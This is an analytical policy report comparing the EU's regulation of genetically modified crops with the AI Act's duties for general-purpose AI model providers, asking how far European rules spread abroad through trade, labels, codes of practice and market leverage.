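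Decisions remained slow after the halt ended. In the *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report*, written for the American government, Cohen (2007) counted nine approvals since 1998 and more than 35 events still waiting. The EU has authorised only one new crop for cultivation since 1998, a starch potato called Amflora. It was approved in 2010, and BASF withdrew it from Europe two years later.

The halt affected maize and soybeans differently. Most American GM soybeans carried a single genetic modification that the EU had approved in 1996, so they kept arriving throughout. American maize farmers planted several newer modifications that the EU had not approved, and because maize was mixed in storage, their sales to Europe collapsed. They kept planting GM maize, which they could sell at home and in other countries.

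### Where farmers grow GM crops

Farmers planted 216.0 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, 2.5 per cent more than the year before, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Brazil reached 70 million hectares. The United States planted 75.4 million in 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025), and its area barely changed in 2025. China planted much less, but its area grew by 79 per cent in a year as farmers took up GM maize and soybeans.

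The area planted with genetically modified crops is concentrated in a few countries and crops. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada had 85.2 per cent of it in 2024, according to the French news site Inf'OGM. Soybeans covered 49 per cent of the area in 2025 and maize 35 per cent, with cotton and rapeseed making up most of the rest, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry's *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*. ISAAA (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, gives a higher figure for the United States in 2024, at 79.9 million hectares, but the same countries lead its ranking.

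In the EU, only Spain and Portugal grow a GM crop. Guerrero expected Spain to plant almost 70,000 hectares of MON810 maize in 2025, and Portugal planted 575. Together they account for about one in every 3,000 hectares of GM crops worldwide. Guerrero puts Spain's share of the European area at roughly 95 per cent, but these figures put it above 99.

The area planted with MON810 in Europe has also shrunk, from 136,338 hectares in 2016 to 100,927 in 2021, when it made up 0.7 per cent of the EU's maize, according to Inf'OGM. The French food safety agency, Anses, reports that it fell to 48,225 hectares in 2023 and rose to 70,317 in 2024. Regulation is only part of the explanation. Spanish farmers planted less maize overall when reservoirs were low, and MON810 is only worth buying where corn borers are a serious pest. But Guerrero also calls MON810 obsolete, and European farmers have no newer genetically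 modified maize to replace it.

Seed companies had largely given up on GM cultivation in Europe by 2013. That year Monsanto, which developed MON810, announced that it would not seek approval for new GM crops there. ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) quotes a company statement calling the EU "effectively a conventional seed market." Monsanto gave up selling new GM seed to European farmers, but farmers in Brazil and Iowa could still buy its seed and export the harvest to Europe.

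### The soybean trade

European livestock farmers depend on those harvests. The EU imported 14.5 million tonnes of soybeans and 16.5 million tonnes of soybean meal in the 2021/22 season, according to Fastmarkets' *EU annual imports of soybeans and meal fall by 6% and 4.5%*. Imports were similar in 2013/14, at 13 million tonnes of beans and 18 million of meal, according to FEFAC, the European feed manufacturers' association. Imports this decade have fluctuated with prices and harvests. Soybean meal consumption in 2024/25 was the highest since 2008/09, according to eFeedLink (2026), partly because meal was cheap and the EU's own rapeseed, sunflower and feed wheat crops were poor. Bean imports fell to 8.7 million tonnes between July 2025 and mid-March 2026, the lowest for that period in three years. The United States supplied about 47 per cent of them, according to UFOP (2026), a German oilseed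 growers' association.

Most of this soy is GM. Allmark puts the GM share of the soybean area at 96 per cent in the United States and nearly 100 per cent in Argentina, and Brazil's share is about the same. The market for certified non-GM soybeans is small. The Joint Research Centre (2015), the Commission's scientific service, estimated that non-GM products made up about 8.3 per cent of the soybeans and 11.3 per cent of the meal that 14 EU countries imported.

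By a rough calculation, Europe's soy imports in 2021/22 required more than ten million hectares of GM soybeans abroad, about 150 times the area of GM maize in Spain and Portugal. A tonne of soybeans yields about 0.79 tonnes of meal, so the imports correspond to some 35 million tonnes of beans. The calculation assumes that a hectare yields three tonnes and that nine-tenths of the crop is GM. It somewhat overstates Europe's share, because other buyers use part of the oil from the same beans.

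Allmark calls it a paradox that the EU discourages its own farmers from growing GM crops while importing the same crops. The two policies do address different concerns, since pollen from a field in Mato Grosso cannot reach a field in Bavaria. But the import policy removes most of the pressure that the cultivation policy might otherwise have put on foreign growers. A Brazilian farmer can supply a Spanish pig farm without giving up GM soybeans or keeping a separate conventional crop.

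Food for people is different because it needs a label if it contains GM ingredients. Most food manufacturers in Spain have removed these ingredients to avoid the label, according to Guerrero, and products with a GM label are rare in Spanish shops. International food companies did much the same across Europe but kept using GM maize and soybeans in the United States, so the labelling rule changed recipes only for the European market. Most of the feed trade was unaffected because the volume of food-grade ingredients is small.

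### Labels spread further than restrictions

The EU began to require labels on GM food in 1997. Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand followed in 2001 and China in 2002, and more than sixty countries now require some form of GM labelling. The timing is consistent with European influence, but consumers in several of these countries were asking for labels anyway, after the same news stories and campaigns. Few governments copied the details of the EU rules. Turkey and Russia use the EU's 0.9 per cent threshold, but Australia allows 1 per cent, South Korea 3 per cent and Japan 5 per cent.

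Brazil, the most informative case, adopted a decree in 2003 that requires labels on food with more than 1 per cent GM content, a threshold close to the EU's. The usual label is a conspicuous yellow triangle with a T for "transgenic". But Brazil also legalised GM soybeans at about the same time and became the world's second-largest grower of GM crops. The United States had no national labelling law until 2016, when Congress passed one, partly to stop individual states from writing their own. It took full effect in 2022. The American threshold is 5 per cent, and the original rules exempted refined oil and sugar in which laboratories could not detect modified DNA.

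The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, covers trade in living GM organisms. An exporter of GM seed must obtain the importing country's informed consent before the first shipment. The duties are lighter for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. A government that approves a GM crop for these uses reports its decision to a shared database, and other countries decide under their own laws whether to accept the crop. Exporters state in the shipping documents that the cargo may contain GM organisms. The treaty allows a country to refuse an import when scientists are uncertain about its potential harm, which is close to the European idea of precaution.

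| | GM crops in 2024 (million hectares) | Cartagena Protocol | Label on GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 | Not signed | Required, above 5% |
| Brazil | 67.9 | Party | Required, above 1% |
| Argentina | 23.8 | Signed but not ratified | Not required |
| Canada | 11.7 | Signed but not ratified | Voluntary |
| EU | 0.07 | Party | Required, above 0.9% |

The United States, Argentina and Canada had about 53 per cent of the world's GM crop area in 2024, and none of them has joined the treaty. Australia, another large grain exporter, has not joined either. These four countries negotiated as a bloc with Chile and Uruguay and secured lighter treatment of grain shipments, so the treaty's rules interfered little with most of the trade even before the four stayed out. Brazil, India and China are parties and grow GM crops on a large scale. Members must have a procedure for deciding on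 GM imports, but they do not have to refuse them. The figure for Argentina's GM area comes from Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. Canada's is calculated by subtracting the other three countries' areas from the 178.75 million hectares that Inf'OGM gives for the four American countries together.

The strongest demands for strict rules in the Cartagena Protocol came from a large group of developing countries, whose chief spokesman was the Ethiopian official Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher. For their own reasons, they wanted prior consent for grain as well as seed, and rules on liability for damage. The treaty fell short of these demands. The EU pressed for the protocol's precautionary wording, but on consent and liability it was closer to the middle than to the strict end. ITIF leaves these countries out of its account, which holds that the EU took a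 leading role in spreading its GM policy through the protocol and that the result was a framework modelled on European preferences.

### How much Europe influenced African restrictions

In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize, even if it was milled. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted it only as flour, so that nobody could plant the grain. Several African countries then wrote biosafety laws so demanding that companies did not apply for approval. Ethiopia's 2009 law was among the strictest, and Kenya banned imports of GM food in 2012.

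Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, blames Europe for much of this in *Starved for Science* (2008). European governments paid for advisers and training programmes that helped African ministries draft precautionary laws. European campaign groups and their local partners warned of health risks that European regulators had not found. Education and aid often tied African officials more closely to Europe than to the United States, and exporters feared that European customers would reject their goods. In Paarlberg's view, rich Europeans with little need for more productive crops passed on their preferences to poor farmers who badly needed such crops.

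Others argue that African governments had their own reasons for resisting GM crops. Maize is the main food in Zambia, often eaten at every meal, whereas Americans mostly eat it in processed products or feed it to livestock, so safety tests based on American diets did not resolve Zambians' concerns. Farmers also save and exchange seed, and many officials objected to patents held by foreign companies. Noah Zerbe argued in *Food Policy* in 2004 that American food aid policy served to promote GM crops as well as to relieve hunger. If so, suspicion of the United States may have influenced African governments as much as deference to the EU did.

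The weakest part of the case against Europe is the claim that African countries restricted GM crops to protect their exports to the EU. Coffee, tea, cocoa, cut flowers and fruit make up much of what African farmers sell there, and most of these crops had no commercial GM version. South Africa has grown GM maize and cotton since the late 1990s while exporting large amounts of fruit and wine to Europe. A few trades, such as beef from cattle fed on local maize, did face a commercial risk, but it was too small to explain GM laws across Africa. Fear of losing exports could still have influenced ministers who overestimated the risk.

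Europe influenced Kenya's ban differently, through a scientific controversy. The cabinet acted in November 2012, weeks after a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini published a study that linked GM maize to tumours in rats. EFSA rejected the study's conclusions, and the journal retracted the paper the next year. Kenya's ban went further than the EU's own rules, which allowed the import of many GM foods.

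Several governments have since relaxed their rules. Ethiopia amended its law in 2015 and approved GM cotton in 2018. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019, and ISAAA lists its drought-tolerant maize among the new crops of 2024. AgriBusiness Global reports that Ghana now grows GM cowpeas and that adoption is increasing across Africa. Kenya's cabinet lifted the import ban during a drought in October 2022, but an appeal court suspended imports again in March 2025 while it considered a challenge. The EU's cultivation rules did not change over this period, so European policy cannot have been enough to keep the restrictions in place.

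Europe probably made strict laws on genetically modified crops more common and helped shape their text. Most of that influence came through donors, campaigners and personal ties. Market incentives, which drive the Brussels effect, explain only a small part of it.

### Bradford's reading of GM food

Bradford treats GM food as an example of the Brussels effect, discussing it alongside chemicals in the consumer health and safety chapter of her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. She argues that GM and conventional crops are hard to keep apart because their grain passes through the same harvesters, trucks and silos, and pollen drifts between fields. A farmer who wants to sell even part of a harvest to Europe therefore has a reason to plant only varieties the EU has approved.

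Companies and governments outside Europe did at times wait for EU approval before making their own decisions. American seed companies have often delayed launching a new GM crop until the main importing countries, including the EU, had approved it. For several years Argentina declined to approve most new GM crops for planting until the EU had accepted them. Its farmers kept their European maize sales during the EU's halt in approvals, while American farmers lost theirs. Argentina's policy is the clearest case of a major grower following Europe's decisions, but it did not last. Argentina approved a record thirteen new GM plants in late 2024 and 2025, according to OFI Magazine.

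Bradford is right that EU approvals affected fields outside Europe, by changing which GM varieties farmers planted and when. An Illinois farmer who plants an older GM soybean for two years while waiting for the EU to clear a new one has adjusted to European law but is still growing GM crops. The maize trade also shows that growers did not have to adjust if other buyers would take the crop. Monsanto shelved a GM wheat in 2004, partly because foreign customers objected, but that restraint did not extend to the GM crops already in wide use.

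### The new law on gene-edited plants

The EU is now loosening some of its rules on genetically modified (GM) crops. Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from its GM rules. But in July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that those rules apply in full to plants made with newer mutation techniques, including gene editing. As a result, breeders faced far heavier requirements for making one small, deliberate change than for making thousands of random ones.

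Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, which the EU adopted on 17 June 2026, changes this. It came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old GM rules cover these plants until then, according to the European Commission. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules on how developers prove that a plant qualifies for lighter treatment.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plant is exempt from most GM requirements. Developers must enter it in a public database and label the seed, but the food needs no GM label. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment,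 authorisation, tracing and labels. Member states may ban the cultivation of Category 2 plants. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

The law excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticidal substances from category 1, however small the edit. These traits made GM soybeans, maize and cotton commercially successful elsewhere. Breeders of drought-tolerant or low-gluten plants stand to gain much more from the law than the companies that dominate the existing GM seed market.

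The law does bring the EU closer to other countries on small edits, as Clarke (2026) reported for British farmers in *EU lawmakers vote to commercialise gene-edited crops*. Argentina decided in 2015 that an edited plant without a new combination of genetic material was not a GM organism. Brazil, Japan, Australia, India and England later adopted lighter rules, which differ in the edits they cover. The United States had already let developers market some edited plants without the review it required for older GM crops. The EU therefore moved towards a position that large crop-growing countries had reached first.

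The gap has not closed. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that the EU still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. Opponents think the law already goes too far, and a statement published on the day of the vote accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026). Crops that carry genes from unrelated species, including nearly all the soybeans in the feed trade, remain under the old rules whatever happens in 2028.

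### In what sense the regime is isolated

Among the EU's rules on GM crops, the restriction on growing them stayed isolated. No country that grows GM crops on a large scale has adopted a comparable restriction, and European demand has not led farmers in those countries to abandon the technology. Some foreign producers left the European market, as American maize exporters did during the EU's halt on new approvals. Others made a separate version for it, as food companies did when they kept GM ingredients out of their European recipes. Most soybean exporters had to do neither, because the EU authorised imports of the GM soybeans they already grew.

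The EU's restrictions on growing GM crops have stayed isolated, but its conditions for trade have had a wider reach. Its import approvals can delay new varieties or narrow farmers' choices in countries that sell to Europe. Labelling laws have also spread, usually with weaker thresholds, including to Brazil and the United States, which grow GM crops on a vast scale.

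## EU rules for frontier AI models and how companies have responded

Developers can release new general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe without prior approval, whereas seed companies need the EU's permission to sell a new GM crop. In this respect the AI Act's rules for GPAI models are closer to REACH. Developers assess the risks themselves, record their findings and give the regulator information, all before anyone has shown that the model causes harm. These rules can change what developers do elsewhere only where they require something new, and the leading American developers had published their own safety policies before the EU wrote its detailed rules.

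### What the Act requires of model providers

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the models behind them. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) traces how legislators added rules for those models. Member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and the two sides reached a compromise that December. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that pressed for these provisions.

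Every GPAI provider must write technical documentation, give the companies that build products on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the web domains from which the provider collected the most material. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk".

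According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely, for instance by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against physical and digital intrusion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

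The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) put the number of models above the threshold at roughly 33 in July 2025, whereas the experts who drafted the EU's guidance had wanted to cover 5 to 15 providers. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models.

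Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer can give a small "student" model many of the abilities of a larger "teacher" by training it on the teacher's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing power used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

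### Dates and fines

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties, and its AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

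Providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Commentators often quote a much higher ceiling for fines. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites fines of up to €35 million or seven per cent of turnover as a reason companies might adopt the Act globally. But that ceiling applies to the AI practices the Act prohibits outright (DLA Piper, 2025). The maximum fine for a frontier developer that fails to document its model properly is less than half as large.

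All these duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so an American developer's compliance for its European sales is not yet evidence that the rules have spread.

### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but most of the detail about how to do this is in the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting over eleven months, with about a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all GPAI providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

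The Code is voluntary, but a provider that rejects it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. For signatories, the European Commission has promised to concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This makes enforcement more predictable, but Slaughter and May notes that, under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

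An American company that has signed the Code and plans to train a model above the threshold and sell it in Europe must notify the Commission. It must also adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that sets out how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks. The framework must define risk thresholds in advance, so that the company cannot decide what is too dangerous after seeing the test results. It must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model.

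The company then tests the model at milestones set in advance, both during development and before release. If the results cross a threshold, it must add safeguards, delay the release or stop development. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company policies, the Code requires signatories to base these decisions on whether the risks are acceptable. But each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable", so a cautious developer and a reckless one could reach different answers about similar models.

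For each model, the company also sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the tests and why the company considers the risks acceptable. The report is due when the model reaches the market or shortly afterwards, according to Soder and Prović. REACH has a stricter deadline, requiring registration before the first sale. The Code also requires evaluations by outside experts, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the company must report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health.

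The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The requirements can therefore rise as testing improves, without a new law. This also makes the EU's standard depend partly on the companies it regulates, since those companies do much of the best work on testing frontier models.

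### Who signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code.

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and every other leading Chinese developer |

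About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has since shrunk, but the large developers remain on it. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model above the threshold, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some support from Slaughter and May, which thinks that the EU's AI codes exceed the Act's requirements in many areas. Refusal did not free Meta from the Act, and the company did not reject every safety commitment. It issued a new version of its own frontier AI framework in the same month. In August 2026 it accepted a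 separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported.

The signatures are good evidence that most leading American developers want to stay in the European market and have chosen the easiest route to compliance, but not that they changed their practices. Slaughter and May describes pressure to sign from the AI Office and from competitors' decisions to sign. A company could yield to both after finding that the Code required little beyond what it was already doing.

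### What developers were already doing

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before the Code appeared in July 2025. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, the same month EU negotiators agreed on the Act's rules for models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to test models before deployment and to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published one that month, and Meta did so in early 2025.

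Soder and Prović conclude that the Code's framework mirrors these earlier policies. In their view, the EU designed the Code more to give legal force to norms that governments and companies already largely accepted than to export new rules through the Brussels effect. They make an exception for copyright, where the Code reflects existing EU law. On this account, the main ideas came to Brussels from California and London, so any similarity between the Code and American practice today is weak evidence of European influence.

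But the EU rules do add to earlier practice, more in some areas than in others.

| Subject | Leading developers before the Code | What the EU rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Published voluntarily; the company could rewrite it at will | Prescribed contents and four compulsory risks |
| Evaluations | Tests before major releases, some by outside experts | Fixed milestones throughout development; outside evaluation unless an exception applies |
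| Report on each model | Public "system cards" with contents the company chose | A report to the AI Office that justifies the release |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to tell a regulator | Reports within fixed deadlines |
| Training data | Little public information | A public summary on an official template |

The biggest additions in the EU rules concern what companies must disclose and to whom. The duties to test models and manage risks are closer to what the leading developers had already promised. Those promises were weaker than legal duties, however, and the developers' frameworks did not prove that the companies had carried out every test described in them.

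OpenAI's recent documents fit this pattern. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the EU's Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) stressed that the company had tested models and published system cards for years. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it behaved responsibly without being required to by law, but the dates of its earlier documents support much of the claim.

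OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company removed it from the tracked categories and said it would handle the problem through other policies. The Code, published three months later, made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk category, and OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, although its announcement cited the company's own research on the subject.

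These changes are small and concern what the companies wrote, and it is unclear how much they changed testing. But they suggest how a rule copied from industry can still affect companies. A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a signatory that stopped assessing one of the four compulsory risks would have to explain itself to the AI Office. The Code may therefore affect conduct mainly by stopping companies from abandoning earlier promises. Comparing the Code with their policies on the day it was published would not show that effect.

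The Code has also begun to serve as a template. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer by METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on existing company policies and the California law. A developer that started from this sample would organise its work in the EU's categories, even for models it never sold in Europe. Nobody has shown that a leading developer has used it.

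American demands make it harder to tell how much the EU has influenced companies. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, so OpenAI would have needed a document much like its new one even without the Code. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The pledge is not law, but if the companies keep it, the European rules will require less beyond what they already do.

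For Chinese developers the gap between the rules and existing practice is wider. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison lists published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised one in Seoul. The EU rules would change Chinese developers' practices the most, but these companies have so far shown the least interest in the Code.

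Premise 2 of the argument for global spread, that the rule requires more than producers already do, is therefore largely true of Chinese developers. For the leading American developers, it is true mainly of disclosure and duties to the regulator, which don't necessarily require changes to the model. The clearest change to a product comes from a different part of the Act, which covers marking AI-generated content. According to Slaughter and May, Anthropic applied a text watermark worldwide and linked the decision to the Act.

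### Companies that cite the Act

Corporate disclosures suggest that the EU's AI Act has influence well beyond the EU, though few companies say that they follow any formal AI governance framework. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in eleven sectors, although Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* gives the number as 2,973. Only 13 per cent of the companies say that they follow such a framework. Of those, 53 per cent cite the AI Act and 12 per cent cite the American government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Of the companies that cite the Act, 47 per cent have their headquarters outside the EU.

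Each percentage applies to a smaller group than the last. Thirteen per cent of the 2,972 companies is about 386. Some 205 of these cite the Act, and about 96 of the 205, or roughly three per cent of the full sample, are based outside the EU. American companies make up 35 per cent of this last group, according to Hajdari, which comes to about 34 firms. Hajdari quotes the Foundation as saying that the effect is "not yet broad-based" and reports that it is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives to align.

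The researchers collected annual reports, policies and web pages and had a language model search them for answers to a standard set of questions. The model could record an answer only when a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. This method is a reasonable way to find out what nearly 3,000 companies say in public, but it misses companies that follow the Act without mentioning it and cannot show whether those that mention it behave differently.

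Other results from the same study give reasons for doubt. About 40 per cent of the companies report that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4 per cent report a policy for human oversight of AI systems, and only 2.7 per cent report a formal register of their AI models. Companies seem to find it easier to announce a structure than to describe how it works. Hajdari reports that companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as a clear AI plan and board-level oversight. The Act may have encouraged this, but their size and line of business may have too. Information technology firms account for nearly 40 per cent of the group, and large technology companies tend to have such plans anyway.

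Hajdari's article opens by claiming that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The data do not support this, because they record where companies have their headquarters, not where they do business. Hajdari later explains that the Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its AI systems or are affected by their outputs. For example, a software company in Texas that says in its annual report that it follows the AI Act may be bound by the law because it sells a recruitment tool to German employers. It may instead have no European customers and apply the Act's standards because it thinks them sensible, or its lawyers may have added the statement to reassure investors. The study counts all three cases the same way, although only the second would be evidence of spread.

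To separate them, researchers would need to know which companies sell AI products in Europe and what each did before and after 2024. Even then, they would learn little about frontier models, because the Foundation set out to study how companies across the economy use AI. Its sample includes 338 producers of materials, 328 utilities and 278 energy companies, few of which are likely to train a model near the EU's threshold.

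## Market size and the option of leaving Europe

A developer that dislikes the AI Act can stop selling in Europe, as a chemical company that disliked REACH could. The first premise of the argument for global spread is that producers will stay. This holds when *E*, a producer's European profit before compliance costs, exceeds *C*, its cost of complying there. The EU then has market leverage over that producer. If *C* is larger, the producer leaves or never enters, and the rule does not affect what it makes.

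A producer that leaves loses only the profit it cannot replace elsewhere, so *E* has to exclude whatever it could earn by selling the same goods to other buyers. Suppose a grain exporter earns $12 a tonne in Spain and could earn $10 a tonne on the same grain in Mexico. Leaving Spain costs it $2 a tonne, so it will leave rather than comply with a rule that costs $3 a tonne. If nobody in Mexico wanted the grain, leaving would cost the full $12 and the exporter would comply.

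### Why population and GDP mislead

GDP is a better guide than population to the EU's influence over what foreign companies make, because it reflects what people can spend. Brookings traces the EU's power to the appeal of its 450 million consumers, but India has about three times as many people and, so far, much less influence. GDP averages over all industries, though, so it doesn't show how much a particular industry sells to the EU. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output, yet carmakers shipped few American-built cars there when it wrote its rules on scrapped vehicles, and American chemical companies sold only about six per cent of what they made there.

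A company can also have most of its users abroad but earn most of its revenue at home. In 2025 Anthropic reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. But only about a third of its revenue that year came from outside the country, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Most of the revenue came from businesses, and less than a fifth came from subscriptions.

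Whether a company should stay in Europe depends on how much it earns there and how much the rule costs, not directly on Europe's share of its business. If a rule costs €5 million and Europe brings in €50 million, the company should stay even if Europe is only two per cent of its business. The share still matters because some costs grow with the size of the whole company. Redesigning a product sold worldwide costs a large producer more than a small one, and regulators often set fines as a percentage of worldwide turnover. Europe's share of an industry's sales also indicates whether buyers elsewhere could take what Europe stopped buying.

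### Inelastic buyers and inelastic producers

Bradford calls consumer markets inelastic in the sense that European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU does, but they can still stop buying. Their demand is inelastic in the economic sense if they keep buying when a rule makes the product more expensive or less useful. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that if European demand for AI were too elastic, the cost of compliance would shrink the market and make multinational companies more willing to leave it. Brookings describes the opposite case, in which a vendor of staff-management software covers the cost of the AI Act by charging more for subscriptions used in the EU. This works only if European employers will pay the higher price.

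A producer is inelastic if it has nowhere else to sell. Inelastic buyers keep European profits high after a rule takes effect, and an inelastic producer cannot replace those profits elsewhere. A market can have inelastic buyers without inelastic producers, or the reverse. European pig farmers depend on imported soy, but the Brazilian farmers who grow it can sell to China. A factory that makes a part for one European car model has no other customers, but the carmaker may have several suppliers.

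### Chemicals: a falling share of a growing market

The EU adopted REACH when European chemical companies accounted for more than a quarter of world chemical sales. By 2023 their share had fallen to about 13 per cent, according to the industry association Cefic, while China's had risen to more than 40 per cent. These figures count sales by producers in each region, so they are only a rough guide to how much Europeans buy. Because the EU exports more chemicals than it imports, its share of world purchases was somewhat lower in both periods.

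REACH cost little relative to the European chemical market. Even the industry-financed estimate of €10 billion over eleven years comes to about €0.9 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of European chemical sales, which were then around €500 billion a year. American producers had most of their customers elsewhere, but a six per cent share was enough reason to stay because registering a substance cost little compared with the profit on large European sales.

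For substances sold in small amounts, leaving the European market could make more financial sense than registering. Suppose a company earned €10,000 a year on two tonnes of a speciality dye in Europe, and its share of the registration cost €80,000. It would need eight years to recover the money and might well withdraw the dye. Companies submitted about 33,000 registrations for the 2018 deadline, which covered the smallest quantities, although the European Chemicals Agency had prepared for up to 60,000. Withdrawals may explain some of the difference, but the agency may also have overestimated how many such substances were on the market.

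Europe's falling share of the market has probably not weakened its leverage much over existing duties. The share fell because sales in China grew rapidly, while European sales also rose, to about €655 billion in 2023. A producer deciding whether to renew a registration still compares its European profit with the cost of the paperwork. The smaller share matters more for an expensive new restriction, because a company that has to redesign a product made mostly for Asian customers has less to lose by giving up its European customers.

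### GM grain had other buyers

American maize farmers faced a harder choice than the chemical companies, since staying in the European market meant giving up varieties they preferred. In the mid-1990s the United States harvested around 240 million tonnes of maize a year and sold about 1.75 million tonnes to Spain and Portugal, its main customers in the EU. When the EU stopped approving new GM varieties, the sales at risk were less than one per cent of the crop, and farmers could sell most of that grain elsewhere at a slightly lower price. *E* was tiny, while *C* included giving up the new seed or keeping it separate from other grain as far as the port.

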